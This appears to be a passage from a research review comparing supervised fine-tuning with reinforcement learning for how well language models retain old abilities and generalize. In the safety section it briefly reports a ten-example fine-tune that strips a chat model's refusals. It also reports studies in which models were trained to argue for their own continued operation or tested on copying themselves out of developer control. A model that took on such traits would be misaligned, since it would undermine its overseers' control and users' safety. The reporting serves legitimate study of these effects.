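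$$\mathrm{KL}[p_{\mathrm{new}}\,\|\,q] = \log\frac{1}{1-w}$$

where $p_{\mathrm{new}}$ is the new mode and $q$ is the model. This is smallest at $w=0$, when nothing of the old mode is left. RL in this analysis aims at the full mixture $p$, which has a share $w^*$ of old behavior:

$$\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,p] = w\log\frac{w}{w^*} + (1-w)\log\frac{1-w}{1-w^*}$$

This is smallest at $w=w^*$, so the old mode survives. It survives because the target includes it, whichever direction of KL divergence is used. Forward KL towards the full mixture is also smallest at $w=w^*$, and reverse KL towards the new mode alone is infinite unless $w=0$. The analysis also shows that SFT keeps a share $\lambda$ of old behavior if a share $\lambda$ of its training data comes from the old mode. The direction can still affect how the model changes during training, which matters in practice because developers stop training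 long before the model reaches the mathematical optimum.

The simulation also has no prompts. All behavior shares one pool of probability, so making new behavior more likely makes old behavior less likely. A language model has a separate set of probabilities for each prompt, so it can become more likely to answer an exam question correctly without becoming less likely to refuse a harmful request. Any forgetting happens because the same parameters produce both answers, and the bell curves don't model this sharing.

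### Removing the KL penalty and the advantage estimate

GRPO differs from SFT mainly in its use of on-policy data, a KL penalty and an advantage estimate, which is an answer's score relative to the other answers for the same prompt. Chen and colleagues tested the penalty and the advantage estimate separately.

Setting the KL penalty to zero left the balance of gain and drop about the same, except in Llama models trained on IFEval. This result is also hard to reconcile with the two-curve explanation. The RL target contains the old behavior because the penalty ties the model to its starting checkpoint. Without the penalty, the objective is just the average reward, and that target no longer exists. Yet models trained with GRPO still forgot little in most cases, so something else must be preserving their old abilities.

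To test the advantage estimate, they used REINFORCE, which weights each answer by its reward alone. With rewards of 1 and 0, wrong answers have no effect on the reward part of the update, so REINFORCE amounts to SFT on correct answers that the model has just written, apart from any KL penalty. This makes it useful to compare with Self-SFT, which trains in almost the same way and differs mainly in how recently the model wrote the answers.

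REINFORCE often learned much less than GRPO, and that alone could explain why it forgot little. Two results in the table don't have this problem. With Qwen on Countdown, REINFORCE gained slightly more than SFT (11.9 points against 10.4) and dropped nothing, while SFT dropped 29.2. With Llama on MMLU, REINFORCE gained 2.5 points less than SFT and dropped nothing, while SFT dropped 38.5. These two results are the study's best evidence that on-policy data protects old abilities.

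IFEval is again the exception. Llama gained about as much with REINFORCE as with GRPO but dropped 7.7 points instead of 3.4. Qwen gained a third as much with REINFORCE as with GRPO and dropped more. Chen and colleagues take the REINFORCE results as evidence against Lai and colleagues' claim that the advantage estimate limits forgetting. That seems right for MMLU and Countdown. The advantage estimate may well help on IFEval, though for Llama, on-policy data still accounts for most of the difference from SFT.

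### How fresh the answers have to be

Writing new answers at every update takes a lot of compute, so Chen and colleagues tried doing it less often. In their Iterative-SFT, the current model writes a new set of answers at the start of each epoch. With both Qwen models on IFEval and MMLU, this matched or exceeded ordinary SFT's accuracy on the trained task, with little or no forgetting.

Self-SFT forgot severely, even though it and Iterative-SFT use the same kind of data in the first epoch, when the current model is still the starting checkpoint. In the second epoch, Self-SFT trains on the same answers again, while Iterative-SFT trains on new ones from the current model. These new answers are closer to on-policy, but the benefit could also come partly from less repetition. Training Self-SFT on a second batch of answers from the starting checkpoint would separate the two effects, since those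 answers would be new but no closer to on-policy.

SFT on answers saved from a GRPO run, which nearly matched GRPO itself, is also close to on-policy. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of training using answers that scored above average during GRPO runs on logic puzzles, mathematics and coding. They ran SFT on these answers twice, once in their original order and once shuffled. For each test question, they measured forgetting as the gap between the model's best success rate so far and its current one.

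The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on coding, the average loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 after shuffling, and the final success rates were 53.2% and 57.0%. In the original order, each answer comes from a model at about the same stage of training, so this data should be closer to on-policy than the shuffled data. The result therefore counts against a general rule that data closer to on-policy always means less forgetting. It doesn't contradict Chen and colleagues' findings about other abilities, because Shen and colleagues measured lost progress on the subject being trained.

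### Experiments that vary one factor at a time

SFT and RL differ in where the training answers come from and in the direction of the KL divergence. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, separated these two factors using distillation, in which a student model is trained to match a teacher's probabilities for every next token. The training text can come from either model, and the KL divergence can be computed in either direction. Their main experiments used 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers and 1-billion-parameter students on medical questions, science questions and Countdown.

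The learning rate mattered far more than who wrote the text. At the lower of two rates, the student's average on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points. At five times that rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, whether or not the text was on-policy. When Piskorz and colleagues tried more learning rates on Countdown, students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less at nearly every one. With forward KL, accuracy on the trained tasks was also almost as high at the lower rate.

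Off-policy text alone is therefore not enough to cause severe forgetting. But distillation is gentler than ordinary SFT, because the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token rather than from a single target token. On-policy answers could still reduce forgetting when training uses single-token targets.

Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with 1,200 training runs in *Disentangling Self-Distillation*. The teacher was a copy of the student with the correct answer in its prompt. Whether the training text came from the student or the teacher had almost no effect on retention, and switching the direction of KL reduced retention in only one of the two models. The main results use learning rates chosen so that no run lost more than five points of retention, which limits how much retention could differ between runs. SFT on the same correct answers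 produced the most learning on most tasks, but usually less retention than self-distillation for the same amount of learning.

On-policy text did not consistently help acquisition in these two studies either. Zuin and colleagues found that students learned much more from the teacher's text than from their own on tasks that contradict what the model already does, such as arithmetic in base 9. A student that still calculates in base 10 probably writes few steps that are useful to correct. Piskorz and colleagues found that on-policy text had an advantage, with either direction of KL, on harder versions of Countdown than the students had trained on, but the advantage did not reliably last after a further stage of RL.

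## What an instruction-tuned starting model does to the comparison

Ren and colleagues' objection to instruction-tuned starting models is easiest to see in an example with invented numbers.

Suppose a base checkpoint scores 40 on a test of instruction following, and its instruction-tuned version scores 75. A developer trains both on mathematics with the same method, and both end at 60 on the instruction-following test. The base checkpoint's 20-point gain on a test unrelated to mathematics suggests that the method generalizes, while the tuned checkpoint's 15-point loss suggests that it causes forgetting.

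That changes only the label. If every method had a fixed end point, the methods would rank the same from either start. The ranking can change when one method keeps more of its starting model than another does, as in these numbers, also invented:

| Method | End score from the base start (40) | End score from the tuned start (75) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 60 | 60 |
| RL | 45 | 73 |

SFT looks 15 points better than RL when training starts from the base model, and RL looks 13 points better when it starts from the instruction-tuned model. Even with correct measurements, someone who ran only the tuned models would report that RL protects old abilities, and someone who ran only the base models would report that SFT generalizes better.

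### How a tuned start could favor RL

A higher starting score leaves more room to fall and less room to rise. Harmon and colleagues give a formula for that room on a multiple-choice test. With $k$ options and a starting accuracy of $\bar a$, the largest share of questions that a model can really forget is

$$F_{\max} = \frac{k\,\bar a - 1}{k-1}$$

because the rest of its right answers were lucky guesses. On a four-option test, a model with 40% accuracy can forget at most 20% of the questions, while one with 75% can forget about 67%. Padmanabhan and colleagues' finding that the scores raised most by post-training tended to fall most fits this account. But the extra room is the same for SFT and RL, so it can widen a gap between them but can't create one.

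An instruction-tuned model doesn't score higher than its base model on every test. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, scaled back the effect of instruction tuning in several model families. The resulting models did better on tests with worked examples in the prompt and worse on AlpacaEval. How far a tuned model's scores can fall therefore depends on which tests the researchers choose.

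Style is another possible cause. RL trains the tuned model on answers in its own layout and way of reasoning, while SFT usually trains it on another writer's. To test whether style matters in SFT, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, taught Qwen3.5-4B to show concern for animal welfare and, separately, to argue for its own continued operation. GPT-4.1 drafted each answer, and then either GPT-4.1 or the Qwen model itself rewrote it to make the reasons more explicit.

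Training the Qwen model on its own rewrites preserved more of its accuracy on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, than training it on GPT-4.1's rewrites, though GPT-4.1's taught the new behavior more strongly. Rewrites by the stronger Sonnet 5 also lowered GPQA accuracy, while rewrites by a larger Qwen model preserved it about as well as the trained model's own. Similarity to the trained model's style seems to have mattered more than the ability of the model that wrote the rewrites.

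The part about RL is still an inference. RL on mathematics may rehearse a tuned model's way of setting out a solution, but mathematics problems don't require refusals, so rehearsal doesn't directly explain why RL models keep refusing harmful requests. Chen and colleagues' Self-SFT is another reason for caution, because it caused severe forgetting even though the training answers came from the starting checkpoint.

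A tuned checkpoint can also make RL easier by answering in a form that the marking program can read, so that it earns rewards from the start. Chu and colleagues' failed card-game runs show that general instruction tuning doesn't guarantee this. In *Reinforcement Learning Restores Reasoning after Corrupted SFT* (2026), the form of a solution was largely what RL needed from its starting model. GRPO was more accurate when the model had first been trained on a few examples that taught only this form. With one exception, these examples also worked better than SFT on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The worst set of corrupted GSM8K solutions lowered accuracy by 43.6 points after SFT alone, but by only 1.8 points once GRPO followed.

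The advantage can disappear when the starting model seldom produces the answer that earns a reward. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports this in a task where models had to answer from a supplied text even where it contradicted what they had learned in training. The best GRPO variant raised the score by 1.7 points on average, though the gain varied between runs. SFT on examples of such contradictions raised it by 6.2 points.

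Staying close to the starting model also means staying close to its tuned behavior. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, analyze a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. For a prompt outside the training data, let $S$ be the strategies that training supports most, $M$ the strategies that work, and $\pi_0$ the starting model's probabilities. After RL with a vanishingly small KL penalty, the chance of picking a strategy that works is

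$$\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(M) = \frac{\pi_0(S\cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

Suppose the starting model picks strategy A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and that A and B work. If training supports only B and C, the chance of success falls from 80% to 0.3/0.5, or 60%. If only A works, the same training reduces it from 50% to zero. RL keeps the starting model's relative probabilities for the supported strategies, but this helps only if at least one of them works.

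In this analysis, unlike RL, SFT that runs to its end leaves only the strategies that the demonstrations support most, however unlikely the starting model was to use them. This resembles the second invented table, where only RL's result depends on the starting model. The theorem is about ways of solving problems, though, so applying it to refusals or answer formats is a guess.

Finally, the starting model may already have been trained on the "new" task. Fine-tuning would then partly restore an old skill, and RL would find rewards sooner than on a task the model had never seen. A model's name doesn't reliably show how it was trained. Harmon and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, whose name suggests ordinary instruction tuning, had already been trained with GRPO, so they moved it to their group of reasoning models. It is unknown how much such overlap affects the published comparisons.

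### Experiments from both kinds of start

A full test would run SFT and RL from both the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same model, then measure performance on the trained task and other abilities. We know of no such experiment, but two studies cover parts of it.

Chang, Lo and colleagues (2026) provide the closest match for SFT in *How2Everything*. They trained models to write step-by-step instructions for everyday goals, such as selling a share of an apartment. They ran one epoch of SFT on 100,000 examples, with the same settings for every model. A judge model passed a set of steps if it found no failure in them that would prevent the goal. The table gives the percentage of answers that passed.

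| Model | Base, before | Base, after | Tuned, before | Tuned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 32.0 | 33.1 | 29.7 | 28.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 35.5 | 35.2 | 35.3 | 32.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 24.9 | 26.1 | 30.2 | 22.1 |

The base models hardly changed, while all three tuned models got worse. A higher starting score can't explain all three declines, since both tuned Qwen models started slightly below their base versions. After the same training, all three tuned models finished below their base versions, so SFT did not bring the two versions to the same final score, unlike in the invented example.

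Answer length may explain part of the loss. The judge tended to pass longer answers, and the instruction-tuned OLMo model's answers shrank from 102 tokens to 74 after SFT. For that model, each additional percentage point of length relative to the reference answer was associated with about 1.2% higher odds of passing. If the same relation holds across training, the shorter answers would account for about 6.5 of the 8.2 points lost. But the base models also wrote shorter answers after SFT and lost little or nothing.

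These SFT results cover only the trained task, so they don't measure forgetting on other tasks. Chang and colleagues ran RL only from instruction-tuned models, except in some runs where they first trained base checkpoints with SFT. From the instruction-tuned models, RL raised scores by 10 to 13 points on the trained task and by an average of 0.1 to 1.1 points across twelve other tests.

The runs that applied SFT before RL started from OLMo checkpoints saved at different stages of pretraining. SFT added 3.4 to 5.4 points, depending on the checkpoint. RL then added 3.6 points to a checkpoint a tenth of the way through pretraining and 20.3 points to the final one. The gain from RL therefore depended far more on the starting model than the gain from SFT did, although the starting models differed in how much pretraining they had, not in instruction tuning.

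Cheng and colleagues used both methods to train a base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, and an instruction-tuned model from a different family, Gemma-3-12B-IT, on mathematics. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent. The bottom row averages the changes on all 14 tests outside mathematics.

| Test | Qwen base: start | SFT | RL | Gemma tuned: start | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
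| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 56.1 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
| Average change outside mathematics | – | −16.0 | +3.4 | – | −26.0 | +0.9 |

On average, RL finished 19 points ahead of SFT when training started from the base model, and 27 points ahead when it started from the instruction-tuned one. So RL can have a large advantage in retention even when the starting model isn't officially instruction-tuned. But the Qwen base checkpoint scored almost as high on IFEval as the tuned Gemma, so it had plenty of instruction-following ability to lose.

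The difference between 19 and 27 points does not isolate the effect of tuning. The SFT answers came from a larger Qwen model, and Cheng and colleagues think this mismatch explains why Gemma forgot more widely. SFT also used a learning rate 50 times that of RL. Both SFT models fell to zero on a science test, from 42% and 37%, but many of their answers may have been unfinished because they wrote out their reasoning first and the test cut off responses after 4,096 tokens.

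SFT doesn't necessarily cause heavy forgetting in an instruction-tuned model. When Joshi and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Llama 1B on IFEval, changing only the learning rate and batch size reduced the drop on other tests from 20.8 points to 3.9, while the gain on IFEval fell only from 26.3 points to 24.6.

### Forgetting that a little training reverses

Some abilities that a fine-tuned model seems to have lost come back too quickly for the model to have relearned them. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) explain this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* by splitting performance into underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge to the task at hand. "Alignment" here does not refer specifically to safety.

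The researchers tested the idea with invented biographies so they would know exactly what the model had learned. A small model first read facts about 100,000 made-up people, such as their birthdays and employers, then learned to answer questions about them. Next it trained on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 updates, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

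Zheng and colleagues then retrained the model briefly on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they retrained after the first 150 updates, and to 96% when they retrained at the end of the second task. The retraining data did not contain the test answers, so the model must have kept them, and only about four points of the fall were a real loss of knowledge. Keeping the lowest layers fixed during the second task raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44% without any retraining.

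Suhas Kotha and colleagues made a related argument in 2024. As Harmon and colleagues summarize it, fine-tuning skews how a model infers the task from a prompt but leaves the underlying ability in place, so a different prompt can be enough to bring the ability back.

Sometimes a model recovers old facts without being trained on them again. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a small transformer on two sets of biographies and then on new ones that resembled only the second set. Recall of the first set collapsed, partly recovered as training continued, and then slowly declined. When the new biographies resembled both sets, recall of both fell slowly from the beginning.

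Their explanation uses a simple memory in which every fact has a key, and all keys share a common component of strength $\alpha$. Early in training on new facts, the internal representation $h_a$ of each old fact moves at a rate of approximately

$$\dot h_a = -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\bar\delta$ averages, over the new facts, the direction in which the loss grows fastest. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all of them shift together. They stay distinct from one another, but the shift pushes the model's output towards the new kind of answer and hides them. Once the model has learned the new facts, a normalization step in the network causes training to reverse the shift. Smaller changes, different for each fact, keep building up and cause the later, lasting loss.

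Palit and colleagues tested this by subtracting the common shift from the trained transformer, which eliminated the collapse. In a pretrained language model, removing one direction from each weight update restored old facts.

Scores can also rebound during ordinary fine-tuning. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), a chat model trained on a series of tasks fell to 67% of its original score on one test and rose to 122% two tasks later. A comparison of SFT and RL at a single point in training can therefore coincide with a temporary low in one method's score.

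Scores on tests of instruction following and refusal seem especially likely to drop temporarily, because they depend on the model recognizing what kind of request it has received. Chen and colleagues' SFT models would be good candidates for a recovery test. If a few formatted answers and refusals, unrelated to the test questions, restored most of the score, the gap between SFT and RL would mainly be a difference in access to old abilities.

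### Safety loss in already aligned models

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues drew attention to how easily fine-tuning removes refusals. They undid a chat model's safety training with ten examples that contained no harmful requests but taught the model to present itself as absolutely obedient. They also found that ordinary instruction data could weaken safety, though to a lesser degree.

Zheng and colleagues repeated the ten-example attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Its safety score on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 100% to 0%. They then trained it on ten harmful requests paired with refusals that the original model had written, and the score rose to about 99%.

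This is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the biography experiment. Refusals are short and much the same for every request, so ten examples might teach them to a model that had never learned to refuse. Giving the same ten examples to the base version of Llama 2 would test this. Whether fine-tuning erased the refusals or only hid them matters little to someone deploying the model, though, because it complies with harmful requests either way.

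Safety scores also fell in Cheng and colleagues' more recent mathematics runs, which used harmless data. The instruction-tuned Gemma model's score on WildGuardTest fell from 77.1% to 48.9% after SFT, but only to 75.9% after RL. On WildJailbreak, it fell from 27.3% to 6.2% after SFT and to 25.6% after RL. These tests had the same 4,096-token limit, so unfinished reasoning may have exaggerated the loss under SFT.

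A model can also lose its safe behavior but keep its other abilities. In another experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained Qwen3-32B models on answers that reflected a philosophy of impermanence. In simulated scenarios, this reduced self-interested misbehavior, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control. Later SFT on harmless data could erase that effect while leaving the model's capabilities intact. The effect survived better when they had mixed the model's own answers to everyday instructions into the original safety training.

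### Why results from tuned models are still useful

Many developers start from instruction-tuned models because they want a specialist that still follows instructions. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) compared popular fine-tuned models with their starting models. Eight mathematics models averaged 56.0% on AIME 2024, up from 11.3%, but their average on IFEval fell from 71.3% to 52.7%. The IFEval average of eight coding models fell from 75.0% to 45.1%.

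MathIF tests mathematics and instruction following together by combining mathematics problems with rules such as writing only in lowercase. On this benchmark, the mathematics models got more answers right than their starting models (65.0% against 40.6%) but followed all the rules much less often (21.3% against 50.1%). Tang and colleagues also trained models to estimate the nutrients in a meal, and one of these models responded to "Hello, world!" with a carbohydrate value.

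Losses like these matter to users whatever their cause, and a developer choosing a training method for a tuned model needs to know which methods avoid them. Several methods may do so. In *Typhoon-S* (2026), researchers trained an instruction-tuned Qwen3 4B on specialized question sets with GRPO and a variant of it. Its general average started at 48.1% and ended between 48.1% and 49.6% in every run.

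*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) compared two starting points for GRPO on a customer-support model, the off-the-shelf model and a version first trained with SFT on a teacher model's answers. After GRPO, both produced fewer hallucinations than the teacher. The model that started from the off-the-shelf version answered more requests in text but matched the customer's intent less well. The researchers suspect that SFT passed on some of the teacher's preferences and that GRPO only partly revised them.

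None of these applied results shows that the same method would do best from another starting model. Starting from a base model creates a different problem. Harmon and colleagues found large gains in base models trained on written-out reasoning, but concluded that much of the improvement came from better instruction following. To look for other effects, they examined reasoning models that had started from instruction-tuned checkpoints. Those given little extra training data had forgotten little and gained little.

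## Training on mathematics alone, from base models

Two research groups trained the same base checkpoint, Qwen3-14B-Base, on mathematics problems and then tested it on other subjects. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, found that RL improved the model on nearly every test, while SFT damaged many of its other abilities. Ren and colleagues found that most of those abilities also improved when SFT continued for longer. These experiments provide more evidence about acquisition than most comparisons do because they start from a base checkpoint. They also measure some retention, since this checkpoint, which Cheng and colleagues also used, could already follow many instructions.

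### Released models and the transfer index

Huan and colleagues started with more than 20 released models that developers had trained to reason, all strong at mathematics. They tested the models on mathematics, on other kinds of reasoning (programming, science, planning and medicine), and on tasks that need little reasoning. These "non-reasoning" tests were CoQA (questions about a passage), MC-TACO (common sense about time), HaluEval (spotting invented claims) and IFEval (following instructions).

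Their Transferability Index compares a model's relative improvement on one group of tests $g$ with its relative improvement on mathematics:

$$G_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{b}\left(\frac{A_1(b)}{A_0(b)}-1\right), \qquad \mathrm{TI}_g = 100\,\frac{G_g}{G_{\text{math}}}$$

The sum runs over the $n_g$ tests in the group, and $A_0(b)$ and $A_1(b)$ are the scores on test $b$ before and after training. If mathematics improved, a positive index means the other group improved too, and a negative one means it got worse.

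On the non-reasoning tests, all nine SFT models in the main results had a negative index, from −3 to −166. Five of the six RL models had a positive index, and the sixth had −7. But seven of the nine SFT models started from instruction-tuned checkpoints, while all six RL models started from base checkpoints, so the survey can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the starting checkpoint.

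One pair of models avoids this problem because both started from Qwen3-14B-Base. General-Reasoner was trained with RL, and Huan and colleagues trained an SFT counterpart on the same kind of data. The RL model had an index of +39 and the SFT model −57, so the starting checkpoint does not fully explain the difference between RL and SFT.

### The controlled comparison

For a cleaner test, Huan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they used answers from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, including its long reasoning, and kept only those with correct final results. RL used GRPO with a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. SFT lasted 1.5 epochs (passes through the data), or about 138 updates, to match the 140 steps of RL. The table shows some of the scores, as percentages.

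| Test | Start | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| CoQA | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

SFT transferred to science and planning but had losses in programming and on the four non-reasoning tests, where the index was −41 for SFT and +29 for RL.

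RL's positive index depends heavily on CoQA. Because the index uses relative changes, RL's rise from 10.0% to 28.2% on CoQA counts as a 182% gain, which makes up nearly nine tenths of its total on the non-reasoning tests. Without CoQA, RL's index would be about +5, while SFT's would still be −37. The results are therefore good evidence that RL preserved non-reasoning abilities, but much weaker evidence that it improved them.

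The index can also be misleading when a model improves little at mathematics. Huan and colleagues trained another SFT model on answers that Qwen3-32B wrote with its long reasoning switched off. On the non-reasoning tests, this model lost an average of 45% of its starting scores, compared with 65% for the first SFT model. But its index was −250, because its average relative gain in mathematics was only 18%, compared with 157% for the first model.

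Some of SFT's losses may come from how answers were scored. In HaluEval, the model judges whether a text contains invented information, so random yes-or-no answers would score about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the scoring software usually couldn't extract an answer from the model's response.

Huan and colleagues asked the models for a resignation email and checked which words in their replies the base checkpoint would have ranked differently. They found 14 such words in the RL model's reply and 158 in the SFT model's. Many of the 158 were words like "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", because SFT had taught the model to reason at length about a request that didn't need it.

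### Ren and colleagues' setup

Ren and colleagues chose base checkpoints to separate newly acquired generalization from retained earlier abilities. They built a set of 20,480 mathematics problems, each paired with one correct response from Qwen3-32B that included the model's long reasoning. Their standard run passed through this set eight times, in 640 updates.

The tests covered mathematics, programming (LiveCodeBench), science (GPQA-Diamond) and general exam questions (MMLU-Pro). They also measured instruction following, the quality of open-ended replies, truthfulness and safety. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, which matters because they had learned to write very long answers from the training data.

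The first attempt to reproduce the earlier result used a single epoch of training. AIME 2024 rose from 14.7% to 44.3%, but GPQA-Diamond barely changed, and IFEval fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. At a fifth of the learning rate, IFEval fell further, to 40.5%, and LiveCodeBench dropped about three points below its starting score. On their own, these results would suggest that SFT on mathematics improves little besides mathematics.

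### The fall and recovery

The longer run led to a different conclusion. The table follows Qwen3-14B-Base through its 640 updates, with scores as percentages.

| Test | Start | 20 updates | 80 | 160 | 320 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7 | 25.7 | 50.7 | 55.3 | 60.3 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5 | 14.8 | 43.3 | 48.3 | 53.8 | 55.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 44.1 | 28.3 | 49.0 | 52.7 | 60.9 | 63.3 |
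| MMLU-Pro | 61.8 | 37.8 | 71.2 | 72.7 | 73.4 | 74.4 |
| IFEval | 64.2 | 36.1 | 59.6 | 63.5 | 67.6 | 68.9 |

(Ren and colleagues' detailed results put the starting GPQA-Diamond score at 41.8%, which would make the final gain slightly larger.)

On four of these tests, the model's score fell by more than a third within 20 updates, then recovered and ended higher than it started. The same thing happened in two more runs with different random seeds. The gains in programming and science are large. The IFEval gain of 4.7 points is less certain, because the test has only 541 prompts and each score has a sampling error of about two points.

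On IFEval, the average answer grew from 3,700 tokens to 28,200 after 20 updates, close to the limit, and shrank to 3,900 by the end. Many of the answers were probably unfinished when scores were lowest. The model had learned to write long reasoning before it learned to finish it, so much of the early drop in scores may not have been a loss of knowledge.

Ren and colleagues give an example from geometry. After 40 updates, the model derived an equation that it couldn't solve, noticed several times that it was stuck, and kept going until it ran out of tokens. After 640 updates, it made an arithmetic mistake on the same problem, found it by solving the problem a second way, and corrected it.

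Short training is only part of the explanation for Huan and colleagues' result. Their SFT run made about 138 updates with batches twice as large, so it processed more than three times as many examples as Ren and colleagues' one-epoch run. By 160 updates in the longer run, IFEval was back near its starting score and LiveCodeBench was well above it. HaluEval fell to 2.3% in Huan and colleagues' run but rose from 54.7% to 76.0% after Ren and colleagues' single epoch. The two studies must have differed in something besides training length, possibly in how they ran or scored the tests.

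The recovery was also less complete in some other models. InternLM2.5-20B-Base improved in mathematics, programming and science, but its IFEval score ended at 46.9%, down from 51.1%. IBM's Granite-4.1-8B-Base rose from 7.8% to 43.8% on LiveCodeBench but fell from 55.2% to 42.3% on IFEval. Long SFT can therefore improve a base model's reasoning in new subjects but leave it worse at following instructions.

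Transfer also worked in the other direction, from programming to mathematics. Ren and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same number of programming examples with long reasoning. The model's LiveCodeBench score fell to 16.2% and then rose to 66.9%. Its AIME 2024 score reached 60.3%, not far below the result of training on mathematics.

### More updates or more repetition?

The long run made more updates than the one-epoch run and also repeated its examples. To separate the two effects, Ren and colleagues compared three schedules of 640 updates each.

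| Examples | Batch size | Epochs | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,480 | 256 | 8 | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| about 2,500 | 32 | 8 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 59.9 | 63.4 |
| 20,480 | 32 | 1 | 48.0 | 45.4 | 46.8 | 59.8 |

Eight passes through an eighth of the data worked much better than one pass through all of it. Increasing the number of updates in a single pass from 80 to 640 helped only a little, raising AIME 2024 from 44.3% to 48.0% and LiveCodeBench from 42.2% to 45.4%. Ren and colleagues describe the early failures as underfitting, and these results suggest that repeating the data is the main way to fix it.

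Hou and colleagues found that more varied answers helped more than repeated ones, but their larger sets added new answers to the same problems. Ren and colleagues' larger sets added new problems with one answer each, so the two findings may not conflict.

Training for too long can also lower scores. Sixteen epochs with a gradually falling learning rate did no general harm, but with a constant rate some scores slipped towards the end. With double that constant rate, the LiveCodeBench score reached 51.3% after 320 updates and then fell to 30.9%, below where it started. Over the same period, the AIME 2024 score fell from 56.7% to 37.0% and answers grew longer again. The later decline that Jin and colleagues saw in the card game can therefore happen here too, but it took an unusually aggressive schedule.

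### What the answers contain

Ren and colleagues then kept the standard schedule and changed the training answers. One version removed the long reasoning and kept the step-by-step solution that followed it. Another used the same problems with human-written solutions, which were short and sometimes skipped steps. A third used long reasoning about Countdown, the number puzzle from Chen and colleagues' experiments. These are the final scores for Qwen3-14B-Base.

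| Training answers | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start) | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 61.8 | 64.2 |
| Long reasoning and solution | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 74.4 | 68.9 |
| Solution only | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 69.1 | 71.7 |
| Human-written solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 59.0 | 52.8 |
| Countdown with long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 65.4 | 61.3 |

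Most of the gain on the harder reasoning tests came from the long reasoning. Without it, the model hardly improved at competition mathematics, but it still did slightly better on every test in the table and had the highest IFEval score.

The human-written solutions lowered every score. The LiveCodeBench score fell to 6.5% after 40 updates and never fully recovered. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the solutions' poor quality, and warn that weak data can make SFT look incapable of generalizing. But the better solutions also came from a larger model in the same family as the one they were training, so their style was probably more familiar to it. De la Fuente and Conmy found that familiar style can reduce forgetting.

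The most surprising result came from Countdown, a game that uses only basic arithmetic. Training on it nearly tripled the model's score on competition mathematics and raised its scores in programming and science. Countdown contains almost no knowledge about these subjects, but solving it takes trial and error, checking and backtracking. Ren and colleagues conclude that these procedures can transfer even when the subject matter doesn't. Their conclusion leaves open whether the model learned the procedures from Countdown or already had them.

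The transfer depends on the model. InternLM2.5-20B-Base has more parameters than the Qwen model but was much weaker at mathematics before training, and training on Countdown raised its AIME 2024 score only from 1.7% to 2.3%.

SFT on long, correct reasoning varies in how well it transfers. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compared SFT on checked answers that two strong models, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and gpt-oss-120b, gave to the same problems. The DeepSeek answers led to a lower training loss but worse results on reasoning benchmarks, so a low training loss is a poor sign that SFT has taught something general. The researchers traced the difference to reasoning that kept branching into new approaches. Removing the answers with the most frequent branching improved the average on five benchmarks by 3.6%.

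### Small models copy the length

Ren and colleagues ran the standard training on four Qwen3 base models to test the effect of model size. Each pair of scores below gives performance before training, then after.

| Measure | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
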